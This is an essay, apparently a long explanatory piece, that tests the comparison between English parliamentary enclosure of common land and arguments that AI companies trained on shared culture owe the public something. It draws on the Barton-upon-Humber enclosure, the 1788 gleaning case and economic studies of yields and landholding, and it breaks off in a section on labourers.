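# The enclosure of common land as a precedent for claims over AI trained on shared culture

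## Common land, shared culture and the comparison between them

Common land in England was land that one party owned and other people had a right to use. The owner was usually the lord of the manor, the chief local landholder, and the users were neighbours who grazed animals or cut fuel there. Between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, most of this land lost its common rights and became plots that only their holders could use. Historians call this change enclosure, and in its later stages Parliament carried it out parish by parish.

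In the 2020s a number of writers began to describe what AI companies do as enclosure. These companies train their models on an enormous amount of writing, pictures, code and science that other people made, and then sell access to the models. People who accept the comparison often conclude that the companies owe the public something. Others think the comparison is wrong, and some think the companies are the wrong ones to blame.

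### What a common was

In law, the soil of a common belonged to the lord. The Foundation for Common Land's *Ownership of Commons* corrects the widespread belief that everyone owns a common, or that no one does. According to the Cambridge historians of Campop (2025), anyone with common rights could pasture animals on the land, and in some places could also gather peat or gorse to burn. An old *Encyclopaedia Britannica* entry, available online as jimclifford.ca's *COMMON*, defines the right as "a profit that a man hath in the land of another person". Enclosure also reached villages' common arable fields, where individuals owned and farmed long thin strips. *General background*, the introduction to the official notes on the Commons Act 2006, puts the remaining common land at around 572,000 hectares in England and Wales.

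Common rights had limits. One cottage might carry the right to graze fifteen cattle, four horses and fifty geese, and the cottage next door a different number. Courts could enforce these rights even against the owner of the land. In 1889 a court heard a dispute over Banstead Downs in Surrey, where the lord was digging gravel out of the pasture. Expert witnesses said the downs could feed 1,200 animals. The commoners normally grazed about 600 but had rights for 1,440. The court held that the lord must leave enough pasture for all the animals the commoners were entitled to graze, whether or not they ever sent them. Other villagers had no such right, only customary use. They gathered or grazed out of habit, the owner tolerated it, and no court would have helped them if the owner had stopped allowing it.

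Economists and political scientists use "commons" in a wider sense, for any resource that a group shares under rules set by the group or its custom. Under open access, anyone may use the resource and no rules limit the use, as with fish in unregulated waters, the usual example. The ecologist Garrett Hardin treated the two as the same in his 1968 article "The Tragedy of the Commons", a mistake that Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. In Hardin's imagined pasture, each herder gets the whole benefit of one more animal and bears only a fraction of the damage, so everyone adds animals until the grass is gone. This reasoning works if nothing restrains the herders, but most real commons had restraints. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had run for centuries without ruining them.

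### Grass, poems and rent

Grass is a rival good because what one cow eats, another cannot. A poem is non-rival because everyone can enjoy it at no extra cost once the poet has written it, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence*. A good is excludable, whether rival or not, if someone can keep non-payers out at reasonable cost. A hedge can keep them out of a field, but there is no practical way to keep them from enjoying a tune that people already whistle in the street.

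A novel is a non-rival good that takes years to write and almost no effort to copy, so its author will struggle to earn a living from it if anyone may copy it freely. Copyright addresses this by making the novel excludable for a time. The public domain consists of works and ideas that no one has an exclusive right to. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a collection of text for training AI, lists three ways a work can enter the public domain: its copyright has expired, the law never protected it (as with US government documents), or its owner has given up the copyright. Facts and ideas are in the public domain from the start. In *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, Carrier and Slater (2025) give the example of a biographer of George Washington, who can own the biography but not the facts of Washington's life.

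Publishing a text on the web does not put it in the public domain. Carrier and Slater note that the person who writes a comment on Reddit owns the rights to it. According to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), popular training collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, consist largely of publicly available data. The "shared culture" used to train AI therefore includes public domain works, works under open licences that let others reuse them on conditions, and a great deal of ordinary copyright material that is openly accessible online.

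Non-rival goods can still depend on limited labour. Garrido-Merchán observes that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but somebody has to host, document and check it, and that labour can run out. For this reason, *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) counts the museums, archives, researchers and volunteers who look after online collections as part of the digital commons, along with the collections themselves.

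Economic rent is income from controlling a scarce resource, beyond what is needed to bring it into use. Suppose a landowner would be willing to let a meadow for £10 a year, which covers hedging, drainage and a fair return for the effort. Because it is the only meadow near a growing town, a tenant offers £30. The extra £20 is economic rent, which the landowner did nothing to produce except hold the meadow. If part of an AI company's income is economic rent, taking a share of that part for the public would not discourage anyone from building models, but if all of the income is a return on engineering and risk, taking a share might.

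### How a company trains a model, and what it then owns

A company building a language model first assembles a training corpus. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, this included filtered parts of Common Crawl, a set of web pages called WebText, books and Wikipedia, according to an essay in the online magazine Bot Populi. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a corpus may hold trillions of them. The model starts as a very large set of arbitrary numbers, called weights. Given a passage from the corpus, it predicts the next token. The software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. This process is repeated an enormous number of times.

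The finished weights capture patterns of grammar, fact and style rather than a library of the texts, although Carrier and Slater acknowledge that models sometimes "memorise" particular works and can reproduce substantial portions of them. Training does involve copying. In rhea.art's *LLMs Must be of The Commons*, the artist and writer Rhea Myers describes how a text is copied from disk to memory, then to cache, then to the graphics processor. At the end, the company has the weights and the service that runs on them, while the texts stay on the same websites and belong to the same people as before. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, and others keep them secret. Bot Populi reports that major firms also treat their datasets and training techniques as trade secrets.

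### The argument that this is enclosure

The fullest recent statement of the comparison is *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026), by P. K. G. Williams of the Harvard–Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics. Williams writes for scientists unfamiliar with the history of enclosure. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Science, free software and human culture in general form an information commons, which many people build and everyone draws on.
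2. The leading AI models could not exist without this commons and get most of their value from it.
3. Nearly all the money from the models goes to the companies that own them.
4. The models also damage the communities that produce and look after the commons.
5. English enclosure was wrong because it did these same two things: it turned common wealth into private wealth, and it destroyed the social system that went with the commons.
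6. So AI makes a new enclosure possible, even though it works by different means.

Williams acknowledges that the AI industry builds something new, the models, rather than seizing something that already exists, and that "in a limited view" the existing commons stay untouched. Williams also says that AI makes enclosure feasible, but that whether a full movement follows is a political question. On the history, Williams notes that commoners were desperately poor before enclosure, that some communities agreed to it, and that economists still argue about the size of the gains. Williams nonetheless sides with the historian E. P. Thompson, who called enclosure class robbery, and adds that something legal may still be unjust.

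Williams seems too quick to conclude that the work done inside AI companies is incidental compared with the work of producing the training material. The conclusion relies on a 2025 calculation by Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel, who estimated that paying people to produce that material would exceed every other cost of making a model. This estimate shows how much the companies saved by not paying, but not what share of the model's value came from the text. The chips and the engineering were indispensable too, and when several inputs are each indispensable, there is no obvious way to credit one of them with most of the value. Goldstein and Salib make a version of this argument, pointing out that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, could not have managed without its janitors, the accountants at its chip supplier, or the parents who raised its engineers, yet no one thinks this entitles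 them to a share.

Williams compares the trillions in revenue that AI executives hope for with the low billions now expected to go back to the people who built the commons, most of it from a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and book authors. This overstates the gap because it compares hoped-for revenue with an agreed payment, though the gap would probably still be wide on a fairer count.

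The claim about damage to communities has a different basis. Williams uses the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's term "peer production" for work that loosely organised contributors do with little direction from either a market or a boss, such as Linux, Wikipedia and science itself. All of these need people who accept good contributions and reject bad ones, and machine-written submissions are now overloading those people. This harm comes from how people use the finished models, so it would occur even if the companies had bought a licence for every word in the corpus. A payment to authors that settled the charge of taking might therefore do nothing about the damage to communities.

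Williams also slips in defining commons, in the writer David Bollier's phrase, as "things that no one owns and are shared by everyone". The Foundation for Common Land has to correct this popular picture of common land. Williams's own historical section correctly describes a lord owning the land and particular local people having rights in it. The commoners of Banstead won by pointing to rights for a definite number of animals, so anyone who models an argument on commoners' loss needs to identify the equivalent right or explain why a wrong can occur without one.

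Other writers identify the enclosure differently. The Bot Populi essay on training corpora attributes it partly to trade secrecy, which stops outside researchers from examining or building on what companies made from public material. In another essay in the Bot Populi series, the author argues that AI firms are enclosing "economically relevant intellectual capacity" and asks what the equivalent of ground rent would be today, meaning a payment to the public from those who hold the enclosed land. The author does not want stronger copyright and thinks progressives are making a mistake by rushing to defend it.

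### Two rival readings

Goldstein and Salib reject the premise that training takes anything away, because ideas are non-rival. They argue that copyright exists to give people just enough reason to produce ideas before everyone can use them freely. If AI writes bad poetry, readers will keep buying human poetry, and poets need no protection from training. If AI writes good poetry cheaply, the public no longer needs to reward poets with a monopoly. They admit an exception, though they doubt it will happen. AI might be able to imitate every style without being able to invent new ones, in which case poets would lose their reason to try new styles and the art would stagnate.

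Hoag, in *Why AI Training Should Fall Outside Copyright's Domain*, goes further and denies that training makes a "copy" in the legal sense, since the weights contain only statistics. Carrier and Slater also think that training should be lawful, but they and Myers accept that it makes copies, which is the more natural description of what the computers do. Hoag adds that training leaves every traditional market for the works intact. This is a factual claim about sales and commissions, and Goldstein and Salib do not rely on it. They expect that good, cheap machine writing would put human authors out of work, call this tragic, and propose something like a universal basic income funded by general taxation. So a person can hold that the companies removed nothing and still think that AI training will leave people worse off and that they deserve help.

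The remaining reading treats copyright, rather than AI training, as the enclosure. The legal scholar James Boyle described the growth of intellectual property as a "second enclosure" two decades before the current dispute. Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, warns of proposals to "fence off public information" through contracts, technical barriers and broad readings of copyright. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with money in AI companies, so the view suits the firm's interests. But determined critics of large technology companies hold it too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that no one could find and pay the owners of billions of works, so a duty to license would limit AI development to firms that already own large archives or can afford to buy access to them. Its example is Ross Intelligence,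 a start-up that wanted to train a legal search tool on the publisher Westlaw's summaries of public-domain court opinions. Westlaw refused a licence and sued, and the lawsuit put Ross out of business.

Carrier and Slater calculate how much artists could receive from Stability AI, an image-generation company worth about $1 billion when its model became prominent. The model had trained on more than two billion images, so liquidating the company and giving artists all the proceeds would pay them about fifty cents per image, once. The novelist Cory Doctorow doubts that artists would receive even that. In Pluralistic's *Supreme Court saves artists from AI*, a post of March 2026, he argues that publishers and studios would use their bargaining power to make every contract transfer any new right over training to them. In Pluralistic's *IP can't save you from AI*, from August of that year, he argues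 that such a right would harm search engines, archives and dictionaries, which all depend on analysing other people's texts without permission.

This argument is persuasive against a new right to control the analysis of published work. It is less persuasive against rights that authors already have, because enforcing an old boundary is different from putting up a new one, and whether existing copyright covers training is still being disputed in court. The argument also doesn't address closed weights. Myers addresses them by holding that culture and models must both belong to the commons, so companies should be free to train on open culture, and the weights should be open too. White, in *Wait, not like that*, also opposes paywalls and tighter licences, because they shut out the readers whom open projects exist to serve, but thinks that AI companies may kill those projects by draining their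 resources and giving nothing back.

### Four questions

Much of this disagreement depends on facts that differ from case to case. One is who held what right before the change. A right that a court will enforce, a habit that an owner tolerates and a sense that something belongs to everyone give very different grounds for complaint. Another is what use was lost. Enclosure could leave a cow with nowhere to graze, but people can still read a text that stays online, so any loss must be elsewhere, perhaps in an author's income or in the number of volunteers.

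Defenders of enclosure promised bigger harvests, and defenders of AI promise more science and art. Both cases therefore raise the question of whether total output rose, which matters for compensation because a real increase leaves something to pay the losers with. The last question is who received the gain. An owner's income can rise because the land produces more or because people who used to share its produce no longer do, and the owner's accounts will look the same either way.

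## How Parliament enclosed an English parish: Barton-upon-Humber

Barton-upon-Humber is a market town in north Lincolnshire, on the south bank of the Humber estuary. In 1790 most of its farmland was still open field and common, but by 1800 private farms had replaced both. The Lincolnshire Extensive Urban Survey's *Barton-upon-Humber* (2022) dates the change to between 1793 and 1796. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) puts the start in 1797. The Catalogue of British Town Maps' *Lincolnshire-Barton upon Humber-1796* tentatively dates the surveyor John Dalton's enclosure map to 1796, which fits the earlier dates better.

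### The parish before enclosure

Three arable fields lay around the town on the better-drained ground: West Field with 1,490 acres, South Field with 1,190 and East Field with 1,890. A farmer owned strips scattered through all three and had a clear title to each strip. To the north, meadows called the Ings ran down to the Humber beside a marsh, and this wet land gave hay and pasture. The parish also had separate pastures for cows and horses. The Common Wold lay on the highest ground, at the southern tip of the parish, and people used it mainly for grazing.

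Villagers had common rights over all of this land. After the harvest, they could graze their animals on the three arable fields, so a farmer had his own strips to himself for only part of the year. They could cut bracken and furze (gorse) under a right called estovers, which also covered wood. History Today's *Custom, Crime and Conflict in the English Woodland* gives the old names for the wood rights: housebote for repairing a house, hedgebote for fences, ploughbote for farm tools and firebote for fuel. Turbary was the right to cut turf for burning. Villagers could also dig stone, clay and sand for building.

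Not everyone had all of these rights. *Common right and enclosure in eighteenth-century Northamptonshire*, a thesis on another county, found that anyone who occupied open-field land, however little, could graze animals on the common pasture, as could the occupiers of some cottages. In parishes with a lot of uncultivated land, landless people gathered firewood and furze from it. Villagers regulated grazing closely and seem to have enforced their rules.

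They could also change their farming without enclosing anything, but only if enough of them agreed, a requirement that enclosure removed. Farmers in some open fields sowed turnips or clover by common consent. Parliament tried to encourage this with the *Inclosure Act 1773*. In the preamble, Parliament blamed the "different interests" of owners and commoners for holding back better husbandry.

Barton is a simpler example than most, because landowners there had enclosed little beyond the land next to the town. In many other parishes, landowners had been enclosing land piece by piece for centuries. Heldring and colleagues think Elmstone Hardwicke in Gloucestershire is more typical. One large farm there was already 72% enclosed in 1838, and the rest was still open-field land or claims on the commons.

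### From the church door to the award

Before Parliament became involved, landowners could enclose a whole parish only if all of them agreed. One or two owners might reach agreement, but a parish like Barton had more than a hundred. Parliamentary enclosure let the owners of most of the land overrule the others.

An enclosure began with negotiation among the larger owners. Arthur Young, an agricultural writer who supported enclosure, said that they generally settled the main points and chose their attorney before calling any meeting. *The Village Labourer*, a fierce history of enclosure that J. L. and Barbara Hammond published in 1911, quotes Young and other supporters at length, which makes it harder to dismiss as propaganda. Until 1774 a landowner could ask Parliament to redistribute his neighbours' land without telling them. From that year the House of Commons required promoters to fix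 a notice to the church door on three Sundays in August or September.

The promoters then sent Parliament a petition, a draft bill and a consent document. The document listed the landowners, the value of each holding, and whether its owner supported the enclosure, opposed it or was neutral. Parliament had no fixed threshold for consent, but committees usually looked for three-quarters or four-fifths, measured by property rather than by the number of owners.

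The Hammonds invented an example to show what this could do. Squire Western owns 800 acres of enclosed farms and parkland. A hundred cottagers and small farmers own 200 acres of strips between them and share rights over 1,000 acres of common. Nobody's consent is needed on behalf of the common, so only the other 1,000 acres count. The squire owns four-fifths of them, so he can have both the strips and the common enclosed even if all hundred villagers object.

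Committees could also be flexible about how they measured consent. When promoters wanted to enclose Histon and Impington in 1801, the owners of 1,020 acres out of 3,680 had not consented, which left about 72% in favour. The House sent the bill back to the committee. The committee then measured consent by land tax instead, and the House accepted this even though it put only about 62% in favour.

The committees were not neutral either. They were made up mostly of members from the county concerned and neighbouring counties, and a Commons inquiry in 1825 found that the members who dealt with a bill were generally those "most interested in the result". A powerful objector could get concessions. Parliament let Lord Strafford, who had petitioned against the Wakefield bill, appoint one of the commissioners who would divide the land. But when householders and small owners at Croydon asked to nominate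 a commissioner, the House voted 51 to 4 against even considering the request.

But the rules sometimes stopped a bill. In 1775 promoters tried to enclose King's Sedgmoor, a large marshy pasture in Somerset. George Selwyn, who chaired the committee, wrote privately that the scheme would free his friend Lord Bolingbroke from his money troubles, and Bolingbroke's brother was helping to promote the bill. Opponents, who included several lords of manors, gathered 749 signatures against it and said that only 213 people had signed in favour. The House rejected the bill by 59 votes to 35 because its text differed from the version the promoters had shown to the people concerned. Heldring and colleagues cite the historian W. E. Tate's finding that procedural mistakes were a leading reason bills failed. The rules therefore gave some protection to opponents who could organise and pay for lawyers.

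Once a bill became an Act, commissioners took over. Barton had the usual three, along with two surveyors. Sir John Sinclair, a promoter of enclosure who had 1,800 Acts examined in the 1790s, expected the lord of the manor to choose one commissioner, the owner of the tithes another, and the owners of most of the property the third. Tithes, a charge of a tenth of the parish's farm produce, had originally supported the church but by this time were often privately owned.

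The surveyor mapped the land, and the commissioners called for claims. They questioned residents at length about who used the commons and for what. Claimants had to submit their claims by a set date, often in writing. At Croydon each claimant had to state the legal tenure of the property that carried the right. At Knaresborough Forest in Yorkshire, commissioners rejected several claims because the claimants had described their buildings incorrectly. When Sedgmoor was eventually enclosed, the commissioners allowed 1,798 of the commoners' 4,063 claims. Some of the others may have been duplicates or inventions, so we cannot tell from these figures how many genuine users received nothing.

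Finally the commissioners issued the award, a legal document dividing the land, with a map. They posted it on the church door and had someone read it aloud. At Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire the whole process took just over three years from the first meeting, about the same as at Barton. Under some Acts a disappointed claimant could go to court, while under others the commissioners' decision on claims was final.

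### Who received land

The Barton award replaced scattered strips with compact farms and ended all the common rights. Three families now held 63% of the parish: those of Marmaduke Nelson Graburn, William Graburn, and George and Sarah Uppleby. The Lincolnshire Extensive Urban Survey counts them as three people. Another 123 people owned the rest, and 116 of these had less than 100 acres each. The town had 404 houses in 1801, so even if every owner lived there in a separate house, about seven in ten houses would have had no landowner.

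The three families gained only part of their 63% through enclosure. They were already large owners, which is why they could push the scheme through. The Upplebys also owned the tithes and received land in the enclosure for giving them up.

Compensation followed legal title elsewhere too. Owners of strips received consolidated plots. The lord of the manor received a share for his ownership of the soil, and the tithe owner received another. The Acts usually guaranteed these two shares and left the commissioners to decide the rest. Someone who owned a cottage with a common right could claim an allotment in exchange, although it might be poor land or far from the cottage.

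Many of the people who used such rights were tenants. At Burton Latimer in Northamptonshire, a cottage right usually allowed a cow, a horse and ten sheep, according to burtonlatimer.info, a local history site. In 1803 only four of the cottages there belonged to the people living in them. When a right ended, the landlord received the allotment and the tenant lost the grazing. The consent document listed only owners, not tenants.

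People with no provable right fared worst, usually receiving little or nothing. A family might have cut turf and kept geese on the common for generations without knowing whether they had a right to do so or the owner merely tolerated it. A few Acts set aside a small plot for the poor, but as charity from the promoters, not payment for a loss. Documenting a claim is also difficult in the copyright settlements over AI training.

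### The gleaning case

While landowners were planning enclosures like Barton's, a court had to decide whether the poor had a right to glean, a very old practice of gathering the ears of grain that harvesters leave behind. King (2009) points out in *Legal change, customary right and social conflict in late eighteenth-century England* that gleaning was important to many labouring families. In 1787 Mary Houghton gleaned barley on James Steel's land at Timworth in Suffolk, and Steel sued her and her husband for trespass. The Court of Common Pleas decided the case, *Steel against Houghton et Uxor* ("and wife"), the following year.

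The Houghtons did not deny that she had taken the barley. They said in their defence that they were poor and legally settled in the parish, and that Steel had already carried off his crop. They argued that people in this position had a right to glean under the common law, the general law that judges applied across England.

Lord Loughborough rejected the claim that the poor had a common-law right to glean. Property, he said, means exclusive enjoyment, and only something inexhaustible, such as a stream that never runs dry, could be open to everyone. A common-law right would also have to exist everywhere, but gleaning was unknown in some districts and the practice varied elsewhere. Helping the poor was a religious duty, and they could not turn it into a legal claim. He added that gleaning would hurt the poor, because it reduced the profits of the farmers who paid the parish rates that supported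 them. His colleague Mr Justice Gould disagreed, and thought that local variations in the practice did not disprove a general right.

Loughborough's last argument is weak, because a family kept everything it gleaned but would receive only part of a farmer's extra profit, through the rates, if it received any. His point about exclusive enjoyment also doesn't fit all English property. Farmers at Barton owned their strips but still had to let other people's animals in after the harvest. Courts recognised grazing rights like this one, which belonged to particular holdings and had known limits, but not gleaning, which was claimed for the poor in general. Families continued to glean in many villages, but the law now supported any farmer who objected.

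The case shows what commissioners would look for when a villager's claim rested only on long use, though it did not concern a common or an enclosure Act. It also bears on the claim that AI companies owe the public for shared culture. An author with a copyright is somewhat like a farmer with strips in the open field, while someone who says that culture belongs to everybody is closer to Mary Houghton, who had only long use to rely on. A text is non-rival, so it is inexhaustible in the sense Loughborough meant when he spoke of a stream. This helps the companies' critics argue that the public can share it, but it also means that the companies can use it without depleting it.

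### Why a small owner might have to sell

The cost of enclosure could make a farmer lose his farm even if his title was perfect and the commissioner was honest. The owners paid for the lawyers, the survey, the commissioners, the new roads and the fences, each according to the size of his holding. Heldring and colleagues, using figures from the historian Michael Turner, put the total at £12 an acre or more on average. At £12 an acre, the bill for a 20-acre farm was £240, nearly five years' income for a farm that earned roughly £50 a year in the late eighteenth century. The average covers the whole period of parliamentary enclosure, and the cost in a particular parish could be quite different.

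If the farmer borrowed the whole £240 at 5%, the highest rate the law then allowed, the interest would be £12 a year, about a quarter of what the farm earned, before he repaid any of the loan. But lenders had little reason to risk lending to him when they could lend to a large estate instead. If he sold land at £30 an acre to pay the bill, he would have to sell eight of his 20 acres. The remaining 12 would have to feed the animals he used to graze on the common.

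Enclosure might make an owner's land more productive in later years, but he had to pay the costs first. A large owner could wait for the return, while a small one might have to sell to a larger neighbour. Opposing the bill could make things worse, because opposition raised its cost and objectors still owed their share if the enclosure went ahead. Charging every owner the same amount per acre looks fair, but even without any cheating it put much more pressure on people without savings or credit.

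### Was it robbery?

In *Capital*, Karl Marx called enclosure Acts "decrees by which the landowners grant themselves the people's land". In 1963, E. P. Thompson called enclosure "class robbery" and added that it followed fair rules of property and law, which property owners had laid down.

Other historians who studied the commissioners' conduct have mostly judged it favourably. Tate found that the commissioners showed "almost an excessive regard for legality". According to Heldring and colleagues, scholars now generally agree that there was little corruption, and that words such as "stolen" and "robbery" are therefore inaccurate.

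That conclusion is a better reply to Marx than to Thompson. Marx was wrong about who owned the commons and the strips when he called them "the people's land." But Thompson had already granted that the landowners followed the rules. He objected to who made them, and a study of how carefully commissioners applied an Act cannot settle that objection. Even if the commissioners were as careful as Tate found, they were working for the people who had appointed them and drafted the Act.

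Some of the best evidence that the poor lost out also involves no dishonesty. Lord Lincoln, introducing a reform of the system in 1845, told the Commons that its committees had neglected the rights of the poor "in nineteen cases out of twenty". He thought the neglect was unintentional, because a poor man could not afford to come to London with a lawyer and witnesses, so the committees never heard his claim. Lincoln was arguing for his own bill and the proportion is a figure of speech, but his explanation is believable and fits what happened at Croydon.

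For someone who held a legal right and received land for it, enclosure seems closer to a forced sale than to robbery, with terms set by people whom the main buyers had chosen. The word "robbery" has more force for the tenant who lost the use of a cottage right, or the family that could not prove it had one. They lost part of their living and usually received nothing, and even scrupulous commissioners could not award land for a claim that the law did not recognise. Whether this was robbery depends on whether long use creates a moral claim that the law ought to have recognised. Tate's evidence does not bear on that question, and Thompson's answer can be right even if every commissioner was honest.

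### The commons that survived

Some villagers defended their customs successfully. Those at Great Wishford in Wiltshire kept their right to gather wood, and History Today reports that villagers still reaffirm it every 29 May. Organised national opposition came much later, when towns had grown and the commons around them had become valuable as building land. In 1865 the Liberal politician George Shaw-Lefevre and others founded the Commons Preservation Society to keep these commons open.

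The society's supporters looked for people who still held common rights and helped them enforce those rights in court. In 1866 Lord Brownlow fenced off more than 400 acres of Berkhamsted Common in Hertfordshire with iron fences. Augustus Smith, a landowner with rights there, brought in a trainload of labourers from London to take the fences down overnight. The courts later ruled in his favour. At Epping Forest, on the edge of London, landowners had fenced off large areas. The City of London owned a nearby cemetery on land that carried grazing rights over the forest, and it used those rights to have the enclosures declared unlawful in 1874. Four years later Parliament put the forest under the City's care as a public open space.

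Most of the Londoners who walked in Epping Forest had no right to graze animals there. They benefited because someone else had a right that a court would enforce and that was incompatible with fences. Enforcing such a right in court also saved Banstead Downs in 1889.

The Commons Act of 1876 required promoters of a new enclosure to show that it would benefit the neighbourhood as well as private interests. It also made it easier to regulate a common and keep it open instead. Few enclosures followed, but most of the common land worth ploughing had already been enclosed, and the Act did not reopen it.

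By this time, brickmakers at Barton were digging clay from the old marsh and pastures along the Humber. The town had five brickyards in 1861 and fifteen by 1900. Villagers could once dig clay on the commons for their own building, though they probably had no right to make bricks for sale. After the award they had no claim on the clay at all, and any rent from it went to the plots' owners.

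## What enclosure did to harvests, wages and landholding

In 1808 Arthur Young, an agricultural writer who supported enclosure, compared two neighbouring Cambridgeshire parishes, Childersley and Hardwicke. Only a hedgerow separated them, and he judged their soil "perfectly similar". Farmers got 24 bushels of wheat an acre from Childersley's enclosed land, compared with 16 from Hardwicke's open fields.

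Fifty percent more wheat would be a large gain, but the two parishes may have differed in ways other than enclosure. One may have had richer farmers, and Young had good reason to notice a pair that supported his case. Heldring and colleagues, who retell the story, tried to make a fairer comparison across much of England.

### Harvests

Heldring and colleagues first released their study in 2022, and it was still a working paper in August 2026. They took wheat yields for 3,641 rural parishes from the tithe surveys of the 1830s. Parliament had enclosed 1,163 of these parishes since 1750.

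Simply comparing the two groups would understate how useful Parliament's enclosures were. In many of the other parishes, owners had already enclosed much of the land by private agreement, so they had good harvests and little reason to pay for an Act.

To get around this, the researchers needed an instrument, something that changed a parish's chance of getting an Act but had no other effect on its harvests. They used the strictness of the parliamentary committees, which consisted mostly of local members. About one enclosure bill in five failed, often over procedure, and the failure rate varied across the country. For each parish, they calculated the share of successful petitions among the nearest 350 parishes, excluding the parish itself, because these would have faced much the same members.

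Meldreth in Cambridgeshire shows why the study included parishes across the county border. When Meldreth's landowners petitioned in 1812, the two members for Cambridgeshire prepared the bill, but a member for Hertfordshire reported back to the House. If committees in one area were lenient for reasons unconnected with farming, and harvests there were better, enclosure is the likely cause. The success rate had no clear relation to a parish's taxable wealth in 1525 or to how well its land suited wheat, which supports the assumption that leniency was unconnected with farming.

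By this method, enclosure by Act raised wheat yields by 45%. The standard error is 19 points, so the true figure could plausibly be below 10% or above 80%. The estimate also depends on nearby parishes. As the researchers left out more of each parish's closest neighbours, it barely changed until they had dropped about 100 of the 350, and then it fell to zero. The more distant parishes may have faced different members of Parliament and so reveal little about the committee. Or neighbouring parishes may have had something else in common, such as good local farming, that the controls for soil and location missed.

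The tithe surveys also have gaps, because enclosure Acts often abolished the tithe. Surveyors usually recorded no yield for parishes where an Act had abolished it entirely. Where an Act had abolished only part of it, they rarely covered the newly enclosed land, so some of the "enclosed" yields may come from fields the Act did not affect. Heldring and colleagues got similar results after dropping the places most affected, which is some reassurance but does not replace the missing yield records.

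Their second test uses official inquiries into land owned by charities across England instead of the tithe surveys. The inquiries recorded what individual plots had earned over the years, so the researchers could follow the same plot before and after enclosure and compare it with plots that stayed open. After enclosure, rents rose by about 25% of the average, and they had not been rising unusually fast beforehand.

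However, rent measures what the owner receives, and it can rise without a better harvest. A farmer would pay more for a field once an Act had freed it from tithe and his neighbours' grazing rights.

Enclosure could plausibly have improved harvests in several ways. Enclosed parishes grew more turnips, and more of them rotated wheat, barley, clover and turnips instead of leaving land fallow. Both practices restored the soil, and after enclosure a farmer could adopt them without persuading the whole village. Residents of enclosed parishes also took out more agricultural patents, and their parishes were less likely to have poor roads.

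These figures are difficult to use as evidence against commons because, besides ending common rights, an Act consolidated the strips and rebuilt the road network. Heldring and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of moving from common to private ownership. Yet they also draw the stronger conclusion that villagers had not managed shared resources efficiently, which Elinor Ostrom's evidence from other communities contradicts. The Heldring data cannot show how well a parish would have done if it had consolidated its strips but kept its pasture in common.

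### Why other historians found smaller gains

The 45% rise is the estimate for parishes whose owners would petition if they expected a lenient committee but not a strict one. The method gives little weight to parishes whose owners had already enclosed so much that they would never have petitioned, and these parishes had little left to gain. Heldring and colleagues estimated that the average effect across all parishes was 75 to 78% lower, a rise of roughly 10 or 11%. The 45% figure may be a fair guide to a parish like Barton, where nearly all the land was still open, but not to England as a whole.

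The economic historian Robert Allen found almost no gain from enclosure. In 1982 he compared 231 farms that Young had described on his travels between 1768 and 1770. Productivity was about the same in open and enclosed parishes, and yields were lower in the enclosed ones. In a 1992 book, Allen put the average rise in wheat yields at 1.9%. Heldring and colleagues reply that few of the parishes he compared were wholly open or wholly enclosed, and that the only clue to how Young chose his farms is that he met the farmers at the York races.

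Those are good reasons to distrust the 1982 sample, but Allen also argued from timing. Baker and Conning (2023), in *A Model of Enclosures*, describe his evidence that farmers in the South Midlands had raised productivity considerably under the open-field system, before Parliament enclosed their parishes. Allen suggested that this success raised the value of the land and attracted enclosers who wanted the rent. He called the belief that customary farming held back progress "agrarian fundamentalism", and Marxists and free-market economists often share it. If he is right about the South Midlands, open fields there were already catching up, so we would expect enclosure to bring a small gain.

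The economist Deirdre McCloskey used rents to estimate a moderate gain in productivity from enclosure. In *The enclosure of open fields*, a 1972 article, McCloskey reasoned that enclosure could raise efficiency only to the extent that the open fields had been inefficient, but saw a fundamental obstacle to measuring that inefficiency directly. Changes in rent offered an indirect measure. McCloskey's later work relied on reports that rents had doubled. Land earned about 30% of national income, so a 100% rise in rent would mean a 30% rise in productivity. With other figures, the estimated rise could be as low as 6.5%, and the 1972 article had put it at about 7%. Heldring and colleagues applied the same method to their own rent data and got 7.5%.

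This calculation assumes that wages and prices stayed the same. If rents rose partly because workers earned less or villagers lost their grazing, some of the apparent productivity gain was a transfer to landowners. Judging by the studies as a whole, output probably rose. A rise of about a tenth in the average parish is consistent with most of them, but not with Allen's.

### Who ended up with the land

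The evidence on landholding is less divided. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. Heldring and colleagues calculated it for land value in each parish, using records of more than eight million plots. The mean was 0.74, and enclosure by Act raised a parish's coefficient by 0.22.

Adding 0.22 to the mean gives 0.96, which would leave almost all of a parish's land with very few people. The estimate describes the same selective group of parishes as the 45%, so those parishes probably started well below the mean. The calculation also leaves out labourers who neither owned nor farmed land, so it understates how unequal these villages were, both before and after enclosure.

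According to Heldring and colleagues, J. M. Neeson's 1993 study of Northamptonshire found that the number of small landowners fell by 21% in parishes after enclosure and did not change in parishes that stayed open. The cost of enclosing is a likely reason, since it was hardest on owners without savings.

After enclosure, the number of small holdings could stay steady even as the families who had lived from them left the land. *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women* (Humphries, 1990) cites Michael Turner's finding that in several Buckinghamshire villages many of the old smallholders had gone, and tradespeople, professionals and small investors from the towns had bought similar plots. This turnover is one explanation for why the distribution of farm sizes often looked much the same after enclosure, which had led some historians to doubt that small owners suffered.

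### What labourers had to lose

Most villagers owned no land, and historians disagree much more about how enclosure affected them. Williams writes that "enclosure was theft" and describes the commons as wealth that others seized. Whether this is true of labourers depends on how much of that wealth they had before enclosure.

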